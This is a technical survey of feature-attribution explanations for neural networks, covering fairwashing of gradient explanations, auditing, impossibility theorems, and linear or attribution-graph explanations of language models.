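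The method also requires a good estimate of the surface. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues found each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional space through them. This failed for CIFAR-10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours often show something else. For that dataset they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, and used the directions in which the rebuilt image changes most as the code varies. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expect larger images, such as those in ImageNet, to be difficult and require a lot of computation.

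With these estimates, the projected explanations of the original and altered networks looked much alike and were less noisy than the unprojected ones. Anders and colleagues then trained networks specifically to make the 42 appear in the projected explanations. On FashionMNIST, the resulting explanations resembled the target far less than before, even with more than double the weight on matching it. This is encouraging, but the attacker had to use the same estimated surface as the defender, and a different attack might do better.

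Small errors in estimating the data plane can greatly change the projected explanation. The altered loan model has a slope of about 1,077 perpendicular to the data plane. If the estimated plane were tilted by a tenth of a degree, about 1.9 of this slope would appear in the projected explanation, twice the weight of gender. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) presents a later method that also relies on the data manifold, and warns that new attacks could target the method.

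### The gradients that ordinary training leaves

The theorem shows that a misleading model exists, but only experiments can show whether ordinary training produces one. The evidence so far suggests that training leaves large gradients across the data surface but does not arrange them in a misleading pattern.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured the length of the gradient's projection onto the data surface as a fraction of the gradient's full length. They trained a classifier on digits from a generative model with ten adjustable numbers and 1,024 output pixels, so that they knew the surface exactly. For a random direction, the fraction would be about √(10/1024), or 0.1. The ordinary classifier, which was more than 99% accurate, averaged 0.31, a value at which the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface is about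 three times as long as the part along it. Adversarial training raised the average to 0.68.

The fraction started at the random level, rose early in training, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Even a network with perfect accuracy can have a gradient perpendicular to the surface for almost half of the inputs, as Bordt and colleagues show with a constructed problem.

More recent results on faces are less favourable. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports fractions of about 0.15 and 0.18 for two face classifiers trained in the usual way, only slightly above the random level. Training one of them to reach 0.41 lowered its accuracy from 96.5% to 91.8%. Both studies estimated the surface of real images with autoencoders or used artificial images, so the exact fractions depend on the method used.

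Part of the explanation is that training never touches some of the weights' components. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study data on a flat surface through the origin. Each training step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, all of which lie on the surface. The component of the weights across the surface therefore keeps its random initial value. If k of the m units are on and ℓ of the D input directions lead away from the surface, the gradient across it has, with high probability, a length of at least

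√(kℓ / (2mD))

With half the units on and 90% of the directions leading away, this is about 0.47, whatever the network has learned. A penalty on large weights slowly shrinks the leftover component. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.0005, plain gradient descent takes about 139,000 steps to halve it. Starting from smaller random weights also makes this component smaller.

Haldar and colleagues point out that in this setting the leftover component becomes negligible if training is run to convergence. They then prove that when clusters of data are also shifted randomly away from a common flat surface, some sensitivity to movement off that surface remains even at convergence. Both results cover only two-layer networks.

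Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) note in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that, in a linear model, the penalty draws the weights into the directions spanned by the data. For the loan model, this favours (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), the shortest weights that give the same scores, over the altered weights, which are about a thousand times as long. The bank would have to produce the altered weights deliberately. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 networks with little or no regularization reacted more strongly to random changes off the estimated surface than to changes along it. Moderate training for robustness reversed this, but too much steeply reduced accuracy.

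If the leftover gradient comes from random initial weights, retraining should change it. In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) prove that when two-layer networks start from different initial weights, their gradients across the surface are almost uncorrelated. Their method trains several copies of a network, discards words with unusually large gradients, and keeps the words whose gradients agree between copies. For a negative film review, the largest gradients belonged to neutral words, while the method selected phrases such as "poor story". The evidence is mainly examples of this kind, but an auditor with the training data could use the same idea to check whether an explanation stays the same after retraining.

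### Auditing an explanation from an interested party

A company may have a reason to mislead an auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that making a model fairer often reduces its performance for advantaged groups, which can discourage companies from making the change. Anders and colleagues conclude that widely used explanation methods should not be used as proof that a decision process is fair. High test accuracy does not make the explanations more trustworthy, because the honest model and the fairwashed one can have the same accuracy.

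Checking that an explanation predicts the model's decisions is not enough either, because the explanation can still make the model look fairer than it is. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) trained simple surrogate models to imitate unfair classifiers while appearing fairer. They used data on income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit default. They measured fidelity, the share of people for whom the surrogate and the classifier make the same prediction. Logistic regression surrogates with less than half the classifier's unfairness still had fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% on the four datasets.

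Suppose a classifier's approval rate is 17 percentage points higher for men than for women, and the two groups are equally large. A surrogate can halve this gap by approving another 8.5% of the women, who make up only 4.25% of all applicants. If it matches the classifier on everyone else, its fidelity is still almost 96%.

Aïvodji and colleagues found that such a surrogate had comparable fidelity for people outside the group it was built for and after the company updated its classifier, although they had expected that it might fail in either case. They suggest calculating the full range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates, so that an auditor can see whether the company has picked a flattering one. Comparing fidelity between subgroups can also expose manipulation, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), although every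 imperfect surrogate has some such differences. The paper adds that companies can choose among several valid counterfactual explanations and leave out the ones that mention a sensitive attribute.

Another weakness of methods that query the model, such as LIME and SHAP, is that they alter features in ways that often produce unrealistic inputs. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack from 2020 in which a detector identifies these inputs and sends them to a harmless model, while real applicants are sent to a discriminatory one. LIME and SHAP then consistently make the system appear fair. Sarpong and Commey recommend restricting the queries to the data manifold, which again requires a good estimate of the manifold.

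Sometimes an auditor can find suitable queries without estimating anything. In the loan example, a man and a woman with the same income and taxes are both realistic applicants. Changing only the gender changes the score by 1.8 in both the original and altered models, so the man's odds of approval are about six times the woman's. No choice of slope across the data can hide this difference, and the queries would not trigger the detector.

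Such a test requires access to the model the company actually uses. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) reports that discussions of AI auditing treat the ability to query the model as the minimum for meaningful oversight. It also warns that fairness scores depend on the sample of cases, so a company that picks the sample can make a biased model appear fair. The auditor should therefore choose the test cases as well as run them.

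## What an explanation can prove about nearby behaviour

Anders and colleagues built models that behaved alike on the data but had different explanations. Models that behave differently near an input can also have the same explanation there. Someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell which behaviour the model has, even if everyone involved is honest and every calculation is correct.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) works out what a person must already know about a model before an explanation can reveal anything about its behaviour at other inputs.

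### Reading an attribution as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who must use only the attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when the true answer is no. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest.

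A user who ignores the attribution and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. The two add up to 100% at any guessing rate, so an attribution helps only if it allows a higher sum.

The theorem states that no complete and linear method allows a higher total if the possible models include enough piecewise-linear functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models equals the sum of its attributions for each model. The result also applies to recourse, where a person wants to know how to change a feature to get a better decision, and to the search for spurious features, which a model uses but should ignore.

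### Opposite behaviour with the same attribution

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input and adds pieces elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. In the two-unit network at (0.8, 0.7), integrated gradients with reference point (0, 0) gives x1 an attribution of −0.27. Adding k × ReLU(0.5 − x1) to the output changes nothing where x1 is above 0.5, but it adds 0.5k to the output at the reference point. The attribution to x1 therefore becomes −0.27 − 0.5k, which is 9.73 for k = −20 and −10.27 for k = 20.

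The attribution to x2 stays the same because the added term does not depend on x2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a general version of this step in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. If a function depends on only one feature, a complete method that assigns nothing to irrelevant features must assign that feature the whole change in output between the reference point and the input. If the method is also linear, adding this function to a model changes the feature's attribution by the same amount.

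Distant pieces can also cancel the effect of a local change on the attribution. Suppose we add a tent-shaped function of x1 to the network. It is zero at x1 = 0, rises to a height H at 0.5, and falls back to zero at 0.8:

t(x1) = H − (H/0.5) × ReLU(0.5 − x1) − (H/0.3) × ReLU(x1 − 0.5)

The tent is zero at both the reference point and the input, so it contributes nothing to the attribution. But it is decreasing at the input, so it changes the network's slope there.

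| Height of the tent | Output at (0.8, 0.7) | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Gradient | Output at (0.85, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original network) | 0.9 | (−0.27, 1.17) | (1, 3) | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | (−0.27, 1.17) | (0, 3) | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | (−0.27, 1.17) | (−1, 3) | 0.85 |

A slight increase in x1 raises the output of the first network, has no effect on the second, and lowers the output of the third. SHAP values from the same reference point are also identical for all three networks, at (0.05, 0.85). If a user who sees this attribution answers "raising x1 raises the output" with probability p, the first network limits the sensitivity to at most p, and the third limits the specificity to at most 1 − p.

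This construction requires the input and the reference point to be far enough apart. If both are in the same linear region, a user who knows this can use the attribution to recover the slope for every feature that differs between the two points.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete and differs between the three networks. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the gradient for questions about infinitesimally small changes, which it answers correctly even when more complex methods fail.

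### Experiments on eight datasets

To see whether ordinary networks cause the same difficulty, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used 20 examples to test the attributions. They compared each attribution with 40 thresholds, recording a yes or a no each time. Lower thresholds produce more yeses, which raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so the results trace a curve.

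The curves for integrated gradients and SHAP were often close to the line for random guessing, which suggests that the problem is not limited to specially constructed models. However, the samples were small and the results include no summary figure, such as the area under each curve. This makes it hard to judge how large any advantage over guessing was.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on relevant inputs. In the example, one query at (0.85, 0.7) is enough to find out what happens when x1 rises by 0.05.

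A question about a whole neighbourhood takes more queries. Suppose a user tests random points in a box around the input to find out whether the output falls below some limit anywhere in the box. If no point in the box is below the limit, the test never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is perfect. Its sensitivity depends on the size of the region below the limit. If this region spans 40% of the box's width in each of d features, a random query hits it with probability 0.4^d, and n queries find it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.4^d)^n.

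| Features that vary together | Chance that one query hits the spot | Queries for 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5 |
| 2 | 16% | 14 |
| 5 | 1% | 224 |
| 10 | 0.01% | About 22,000 |
| 20 | 0.000001% | About 209 million |

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, as Bilodeau and colleagues also find. The table's figures apply when the whole spot is inside the box. If the spot is centred on a corner, only half its width in each feature is inside, and ten features require about 22 million queries.

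Direct querying is therefore practical for questions about a few features, such as whether a higher income would change a loan decision, but not for searching every combination of 784 pixel values. It also requires an assumption about the size of the spot, because otherwise normal outputs at the tested points cannot rule out an exception between them.

### What counts as informative

Günther and colleagues ask, more generally, whether an explanation provides any information about the model's other outputs that the prediction alone does not. Their theory applies to tabular data, such as loan applications.

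The definition of an informative explanation starts from the user's background knowledge, represented as a class of functions that the model might be. The prediction at one input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it has a positive probability of ruling out some combination of outputs that the prediction left possible. It is uninformative if every such combination remains possible, however large the sample.

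If the user knows that the model is linear, the prediction and gradient at one input determine the whole function. But the gradient adds nothing if the user already knows the weights. For a shallow decision tree, the output is constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every input and shows only that the input is not exactly on a jump.

### How fast the gradient may change

A tiny departure from linearity can make the gradient uninformative. The function x − 0.001 sin(2000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope at zero is −1, while the slope of x is 1. A user who knows only that a model is within 0.001 of some linear function therefore can't infer that function's slope from the model's slope at one point, which may come from a small oscillation.

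Günther and colleagues prove this for any differentiable function that stays close to a linear one. They change the model only inside a very small ball around the input, giving it the reported gradient there. A random sample almost surely doesn't include the input itself, so the ball can be made small enough to miss every sampled point.

Gradients are uninformative about nearby behaviour for the class of all continuously differentiable functions whose slopes stay below a known limit, because the slope can still change quickly within that limit. They are also uninformative for the class of all polynomials.

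The gradient becomes informative once the user also knows a limit on how fast it changes. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, then for any input y,

|f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · (y − x)| ≤ (β/2) × ‖y − x‖²

The left side is the error of the linear prediction. Suppose the slope with respect to x1 is 1 and β is 10. Raising x1 by s then changes the output by at least s − 5s², which is positive for every s between 0 and 0.2. The explanation therefore proves that any increase in x1 below 0.2 raises the output. If β were 1,000, it would prove this only for increases below 0.002.

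The two groups' views of the gradient are therefore compatible. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the gradient of every differentiable model is a good guide within some distance of the input. But that distance varies from model to model and can be arbitrarily small, and a user cannot determine it from the gradient alone. Günther and colleagues show that without further knowledge, a user cannot rely on the gradient at any fixed distance from the input.

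A limit on curvature also helps complete methods. For an attribution φ that is complete and linear and gives nothing to irrelevant features, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that

φ(x) = ∇f(x) × (x − x′) + remainder, with ‖remainder‖ ≤ LdM/2

when all d features are between 0 and 1. The first multiplication is feature by feature. M is the model's largest curvature, and L limits how strongly the attribution can respond to a change in the model. If M is small, the attribution is nearly the gradient times the change in each feature, and the tent is impossible because its peak has infinite curvature.

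One proposed way to extend the result to ReLU networks is to approximate them with smooth functions. The attributions converge under mild conditions, but M grows without limit as the approximation gets closer to a real kink. The bound then no longer limits how far the network's attribution can be from the gradient times the change in each feature.

### Known regions and stable gradients

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at region boundaries, so its rate of change has no limit. An appendix by Günther and colleagues covers piecewise-linear functions whose pieces the user knows. A gradient explanation is then informative because it determines the function throughout the piece that contains the input. OpenBox provides this knowledge by reporting the inequalities that define a region along with the region's weights. Without the inequalities, the gradient could hold only in a region too small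 to contain any other input of interest.

The appendix also considers an explanation with a stability guarantee. It reports the gradient, a radius r, and a number δ such that the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance inside the ball of radius r. The gradient is then informative even if the model's behaviour is erratic outside the ball. The proof assumes a continuous gradient, so it does not cover ReLU networks with kinks.

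For a ReLU network, this guarantee is possible only in balls where the gradient is constant. If the gradient jumps at a boundary inside the ball, points on either side can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by the full jump, so no finite δ is large enough. Within the margin, the gradient is constant and δ is zero. Reporting the margin therefore makes a gradient explanation informative, though usually only over a tiny distance.

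A range of slopes can hold over a larger area than a single gradient. Within a distance of 0.35 from (0.8, 0.7), the two-unit network has only the gradients (1, 3) and (2, 2), so the slope is between 1 and 2 for x1 and between 2 and 3 for x2. Lowering x1 by 0.2 must therefore lower the output by between 0.2 and 0.4, and the actual drop is 0.3. This guarantee holds about five times as far out as the margin and does not require a smooth gradient. In a large network, though, it would require establishing the range for every region in the ball, including regions that contain no sampled points.

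### Explanations that cover a region

Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation weak if it is any input that gets a different decision, and strong if it is the nearest such input. A strong counterfactual is informative even for very complex models, because every closer input must get the original decision. A weak counterfactual shows the decision at only one other point, and a complex model could do anything around that point. Most software searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so the counterfactuals it finds are weak.

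A weak counterfactual becomes informative if the user also knows the model's score at the counterfactual and a limit on the model's slope. A direct query provides the same kind of information. For example, the steepest gradient of the two-unit network has length √10, or about 3.2, so a query that returns 0.95 at (0.85, 0.7) shows that the output is between 0.918 and 0.982 everywhere within 0.01 of that point.

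Queries therefore have an advantage over gradients for ReLU networks. To draw conclusions about nearby inputs, a user with query results needs only a limit on how steep the network can be, while a user with a gradient needs to know where the gradient changes. Every ReLU network has a limit on its steepness because it has finitely many regions, each with one gradient. But a limit that is easy to calculate may be far too high, and each query then covers only a tiny area.

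An anchor explains a decision with a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments". Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision. An anchor with 100% precision is informative for decision trees of any depth. At 99% precision this no longer holds, because the exceptions in a deep enough tree can fall exactly on the sampled inputs.

This last result exposes a weakness in the definition, which counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. If ten random inputs satisfy a rule with 99% precision, the probability that the rule is wrong about all ten is 10⁻²⁰, so the anchor is useful even though it excludes nothing. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on high probability to future work. The same limitation applies to their proof that any finite number of gradients, SHAP values or weak counterfactuals is uninformative for complex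 classes, since many explanations together could make some models much less likely without excluding them.

The definition is lenient in other respects. An explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny neighbourhood. SHAP counts as informative for some simple functions merely because its values reveal the model's average output, which may not interest the person who asked for an explanation. Günther and colleagues accept this and describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

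### Do worst cases matter for trained networks?

Both sets of theorems rely on models that can be constructed but that training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that the structure of trained networks could make attributions more useful than their theory suggests. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite earlier work in which integrated gradients and similar methods behaved much like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks. If this holds generally, extreme cases like the tent should be uncommon.

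Measurements of trained networks only partly support this objection. Small MNIST networks stayed roughly linear well beyond the first boundary, but most of the larger image encoders did not, even for tiny changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also experimented on ordinary trained networks, and the attributions often did little better than guessing.

The objection also fits within the framework of Günther and colleagues. Someone who says that trained networks are well behaved claims to know that the model belongs to a smaller class. If so, the explanation may well be informative. The theorems show that its informativeness depends on this claim, so someone should check the claim for the network and distance in question. A result for typical inputs is enough for a developer who uses explanations to find bugs, and Günther and colleagues agree that explanations are useful for this. But it is not enough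 when a company with an interest in the explanation chooses the model, or when an attacker chooses the input.

### Failures on simple functions

Attributions can mislead even when the model is simple. The function x(1 − x) rises until x = 0.5 and then falls. With zero as the reference point, its only feature gets an attribution of x(1 − x), which is positive for every x between 0 and 1, even though raising x lowers the output for half of those inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for simple polynomials, where the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

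Interactions between features are another problem. If the output is x1 × x2 and both features change from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1, but changing either feature alone has no effect. Attributions that correctly predict the single changes must both be zero, so they cannot sum to 1 as completeness requires.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies this conflict in networks that build each prediction as a sum of contributions. For a sum of two products that share some features, it proves a lower bound on the total error over all subsets of features when each feature has its own contribution. The calculated bound grows exponentially with the number of features, partly because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Giving contributions to groups of features eliminates the error if the groups match the products.

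Features that always move together in the data can make SHAP uninformative even for very simple functions. Suppose a model has a constant output in each quarter of the unit square, and the data are spread evenly along the diagonal x1 = x2. The output is 1 when both features are high and −1 when both are low. The other two quarters contain no data, but SHAP uses the outputs there because it combines one input's x1 with another input's x2.

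| Output when only x1 is high | Output when only x2 is high | SHAP values when both are high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) |
| −1 | 1 | (0, 1) |

The two models agree on every realistic input, yet SHAP attributes the output entirely to x1 in one and entirely to x2 in the other. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative in this setting for a grid of any size, provided the user already knows the average output. The explanation fails even for models this simple because it depends on inputs that never occur.

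*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about rankings and checks it by computer. When one feature is nearly a linear function of others (collinearity), no ranking can be faithful to the model, complete and stable at once. A faithful and complete ranking can flip up to half the time. The proof requires only that there are equally good models that rely on the features differently. The result therefore limits what a ranking can show about the data or a retrained model, but does not show that the ranking is wrong for the model it describes.

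*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes gradients, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose one blood test measures the level of a disease plus some background noise, and a second test measures only the noise. The best model subtracts the second result from the first, so its gradient is (1, −1). The −1 correctly describes the model's nearby behaviour, because raising the second result lowers the output. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that the second test carries information about the disease.

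## Linear explanations of language models

Most current language models are not piecewise linear, so they have no linear regions in which a gradient would be exact. A linear map can still reproduce a language model's output for one prompt almost perfectly, and researchers use such maps to explain what the models do. It is much harder to predict how changing part of the prompt or the model would affect the output, and only experiments that make such changes can test whether an explanation predicts their effects.

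### Freezing the multipliers

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers transform these into an output embedding, which determines the next token. Three kinds of operation along the way are not piecewise linear:

- Attention gives each position a weighted average of information from the positions up to it, with weights that depend on the input.
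- Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its own size.
- Smooth gated activations multiply a number by a gate that opens gradually. One example, Swish, outputs x × sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 as x grows.

In each case, the network multiplies something linear in its input by a factor that also depends on the input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, a paper later retitled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, calculates these factors for one prompt and then holds them constant. Only linear operations remain, and because many open models have no biases, no constant is left over either. The output embedding for a prompt with k tokens is then

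y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ is a matrix that depends on the whole prompt. Together, these matrices form a frozen-gate linear map.

To find the matrices, Golden has the software treat the factors as constants when it differentiates, which changes the derivative but not the output. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the map reproduced the output embeddings of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million, or about one in a thousand with less precise 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary derivative, multiplied by the input embeddings, did not reproduce the output.

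Normalization turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13) by dividing both numbers by 3.54, their root mean square. Doubling the input to (6, 8) gives the same result. Because scaling the input does not change the output, the ordinary derivative at (3, 4) multiplied by (3, 4) gives (0, 0). Freezing the divisor at 3.54 gives a linear map that correctly returns (0.85, 1.13) for (3, 4), but it returns (1.70, 2.26) for (6, 8), where the correct output is still (0.85, 1.13).

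Golden then breaks each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength, and finds the tokens closest to each direction. A few pairs are much stronger than the rest. For the Marin prompt, the strongest output directions correspond to plausible next tokens such as "most", and some input directions correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin".

### Reproducing an output and predicting a response

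A single Swish unit shows the difference between reproducing an output and predicting how it changes. At x = 2, the unit outputs 1.762. Freezing the gate there gives a linear function with slope sigmoid(2) = 0.881, which reproduces that output exactly. The unit's true slope is 1.091, because the gate opens further as x rises.

| Change in x | Actual change in output | Predicted by frozen slope | Predicted by true slope |
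|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.1 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.109 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.762 | −1.762 | −2.182 |
| 2 to −2 | −2.000 | −3.523 | −4.363 |

The true slope predicts the small change correctly. The frozen slope, 0.881, is exact when x drops to zero because it is the average slope of Swish between 0 and 2. For one unit, freezing the gate therefore gives the same attribution as integrated gradients from a reference point of zero. Both slopes are far off when x changes to −2.

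The two slopes can also have opposite signs. At x = −2 the frozen slope is 0.119 and the true slope is −0.091, so the frozen map predicts that a small increase in x will raise the output when it lowers it. ReLU avoids this problem inside a linear region, where its gate stays at 0 or 1 and the two slopes are equal.

A tiny reconstruction error does not rule out such mistakes, because many different linear maps reproduce the same output. Llama 3 has units that multiply a Swish output by another number, as in Swish(x1) × x2. At (2, 3) this product is 5.28. Golden freezes the whole Swish factor. The half-rule, another convention, freezes only the sigmoid inside Swish and then halves both slopes. Both maps reproduce 5.28, but they predict different effects when x1 rises from 2 to 2.1. Golden's map predicts no change, and the half-rule predicts an increase of about 0.13. The output actually rises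 by 0.33.

| Method | Slopes for x1 and x2 | Slopes times inputs, added up | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze Swish(x1) | (0, 1.76) | 5.28 | 0 |
| Half-rule | (1.32, 0.88) | 5.28 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary derivative | (3.27, 1.76) | 11.83 | 0.33 |

Both frozen maps reproduce the output exactly, but one gives x1 no credit and the other gives it half. The ordinary derivative does not reproduce the output, but it correctly predicts how the output responds to small changes in the input.

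In a full model, the choice of matrix is far wider. Each matrix for Llama 3.2 3B has about 9.4 million entries, and matching the output embedding imposes only 3,072 conditions on them. The error of one in a million therefore confirms that the calculation is correct, but it is not evidence that this map describes the model better than another would. The small number of dominant directions also does not show that the model's response is simple, because a matrix with a single pair of directions can always reproduce one output. Golden acknowledges that the map is accurate only at the prompt, not at nearby inputs, and that every new prompt needs a new map.

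Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, draw the same distinction for LRP, the layer-by-layer method that the half-rule comes from. They say LRP describes how the output is shared among the inputs, while gradients describe how the output would respond to a small change in the inputs.

### Estimating the effect of a replacement

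Activation patching tests which internal components of a language model cause a particular output. It runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures the change in output. Doing this for every component takes a lot of computation, so attribution patching estimates each effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the output's gradient with respect to that activation.

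*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in this estimate with slopes calculated by LRP rules. These rules freeze the normalization divisor and the activation gate, and include the half-rule for places where a model multiplies two signals. LRP also has a rule for freezing attention weights, but the paper's tests did not use it.

They compared both estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts. In a typical prompt, Ben and Anna go to the park, Ben gives a ball to someone, and the model has to predict "Anna". The second prompt swaps the two names. The table gives the correlation between estimated and measured effects for the outputs of the MLPs (the layers of gated units) and for the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output).

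| Model | MLP, attribution patching | MLP, RelP | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

Slopes that are wrong for small changes predict patching better than the true gradient does. This may be because patching swaps in a value from another prompt, which can be a large change, and for large changes an average slope is often more useful than a local one. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the noise in the gradients of deep networks, and cite earlier work that traces the poor estimates in the residual stream to normalization.

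The GPT-2 results may not generalize to other models. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, the correlation between the estimates and the measured effects was 0.622, so the estimates account for less than 40% of the variation in those effects. The improvement was also smaller for attention outputs, where attribution patching did slightly better in GPT-2 Small (0.979 compared with 0.962).

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied RelP to individual units of Llama 3.1 8B, this time also freezing the attention weights. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the units by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced every other unit's activation with its average. Keeping about 200 units was enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing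 only those 200 removed nearly all of it. Integrated gradients needed more units to achieve the same results and took ten backward passes through the network, compared with one for RelP.

This is much stronger evidence than a reconstruction error, because the researchers used the frozen model only to choose the units and ran the test on the original model. But the sentences followed a few fixed templates, so the method might do less well on ordinary text.

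### Attribution graphs

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network to imitate the outputs of the model's MLPs. This second network has millions of units, called features, but only about a hundred are active at each token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as "say a sport".

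Substituting the features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were all prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between each MLP's real output and its imitation as a fixed error term, and freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values for that prompt. The adjusted model then reproduces every activation and output exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, as it is with Golden's map.

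The attribution graph has a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely output. The strength of the link from a feature s to a later feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the slope of t's input with respect to that activation, with everything else frozen. The links into a feature add up to its total input. Since the full graph can have millions of links, the team removes the least influential nodes and links. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

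For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. These paths combine to give 95.

Error terms have no incoming links, so tracing stops at them. In a graph of how the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and the rest to error terms.

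Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph also doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

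Inactive features are also missing from the graph by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model invents an answer, the key reason may be that a "can't answer" feature stayed inactive.

### Testing a graph by intervening

Because an attribution graph describes the adjusted model, Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses, which they test on the original model. In the addition example, they set the features for a final 6 to the negative of their normal activations. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. By this logic, doing the same to the features for a final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

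On 20 prompts, they also switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and the adjusted one and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 40% of the effect's squared size. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause, which would fit the earlier example, where the map with a frozen divisor doubled an output that should have stayed the same.

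These tests are more lenient than they appear. They kept the attention weights frozen in the original model too, so the results leave out any effect a change would have had through attention. Under these conditions, direct links between features are almost certain to pass, and only the indirect effects are in question. The case studies also used whichever range of layers had the largest effect, and changing the output often required pushing features well past zero.

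### When a small change switches experts

The networks discussed so far have continuous outputs, even where their gradients jump. Many large language models have discontinuous outputs because they use a mixture of experts. For each token, a router scores a set of smaller networks, called experts, and only the k experts with the highest scores process the token. The model then averages their outputs with weights that depend on the scores.

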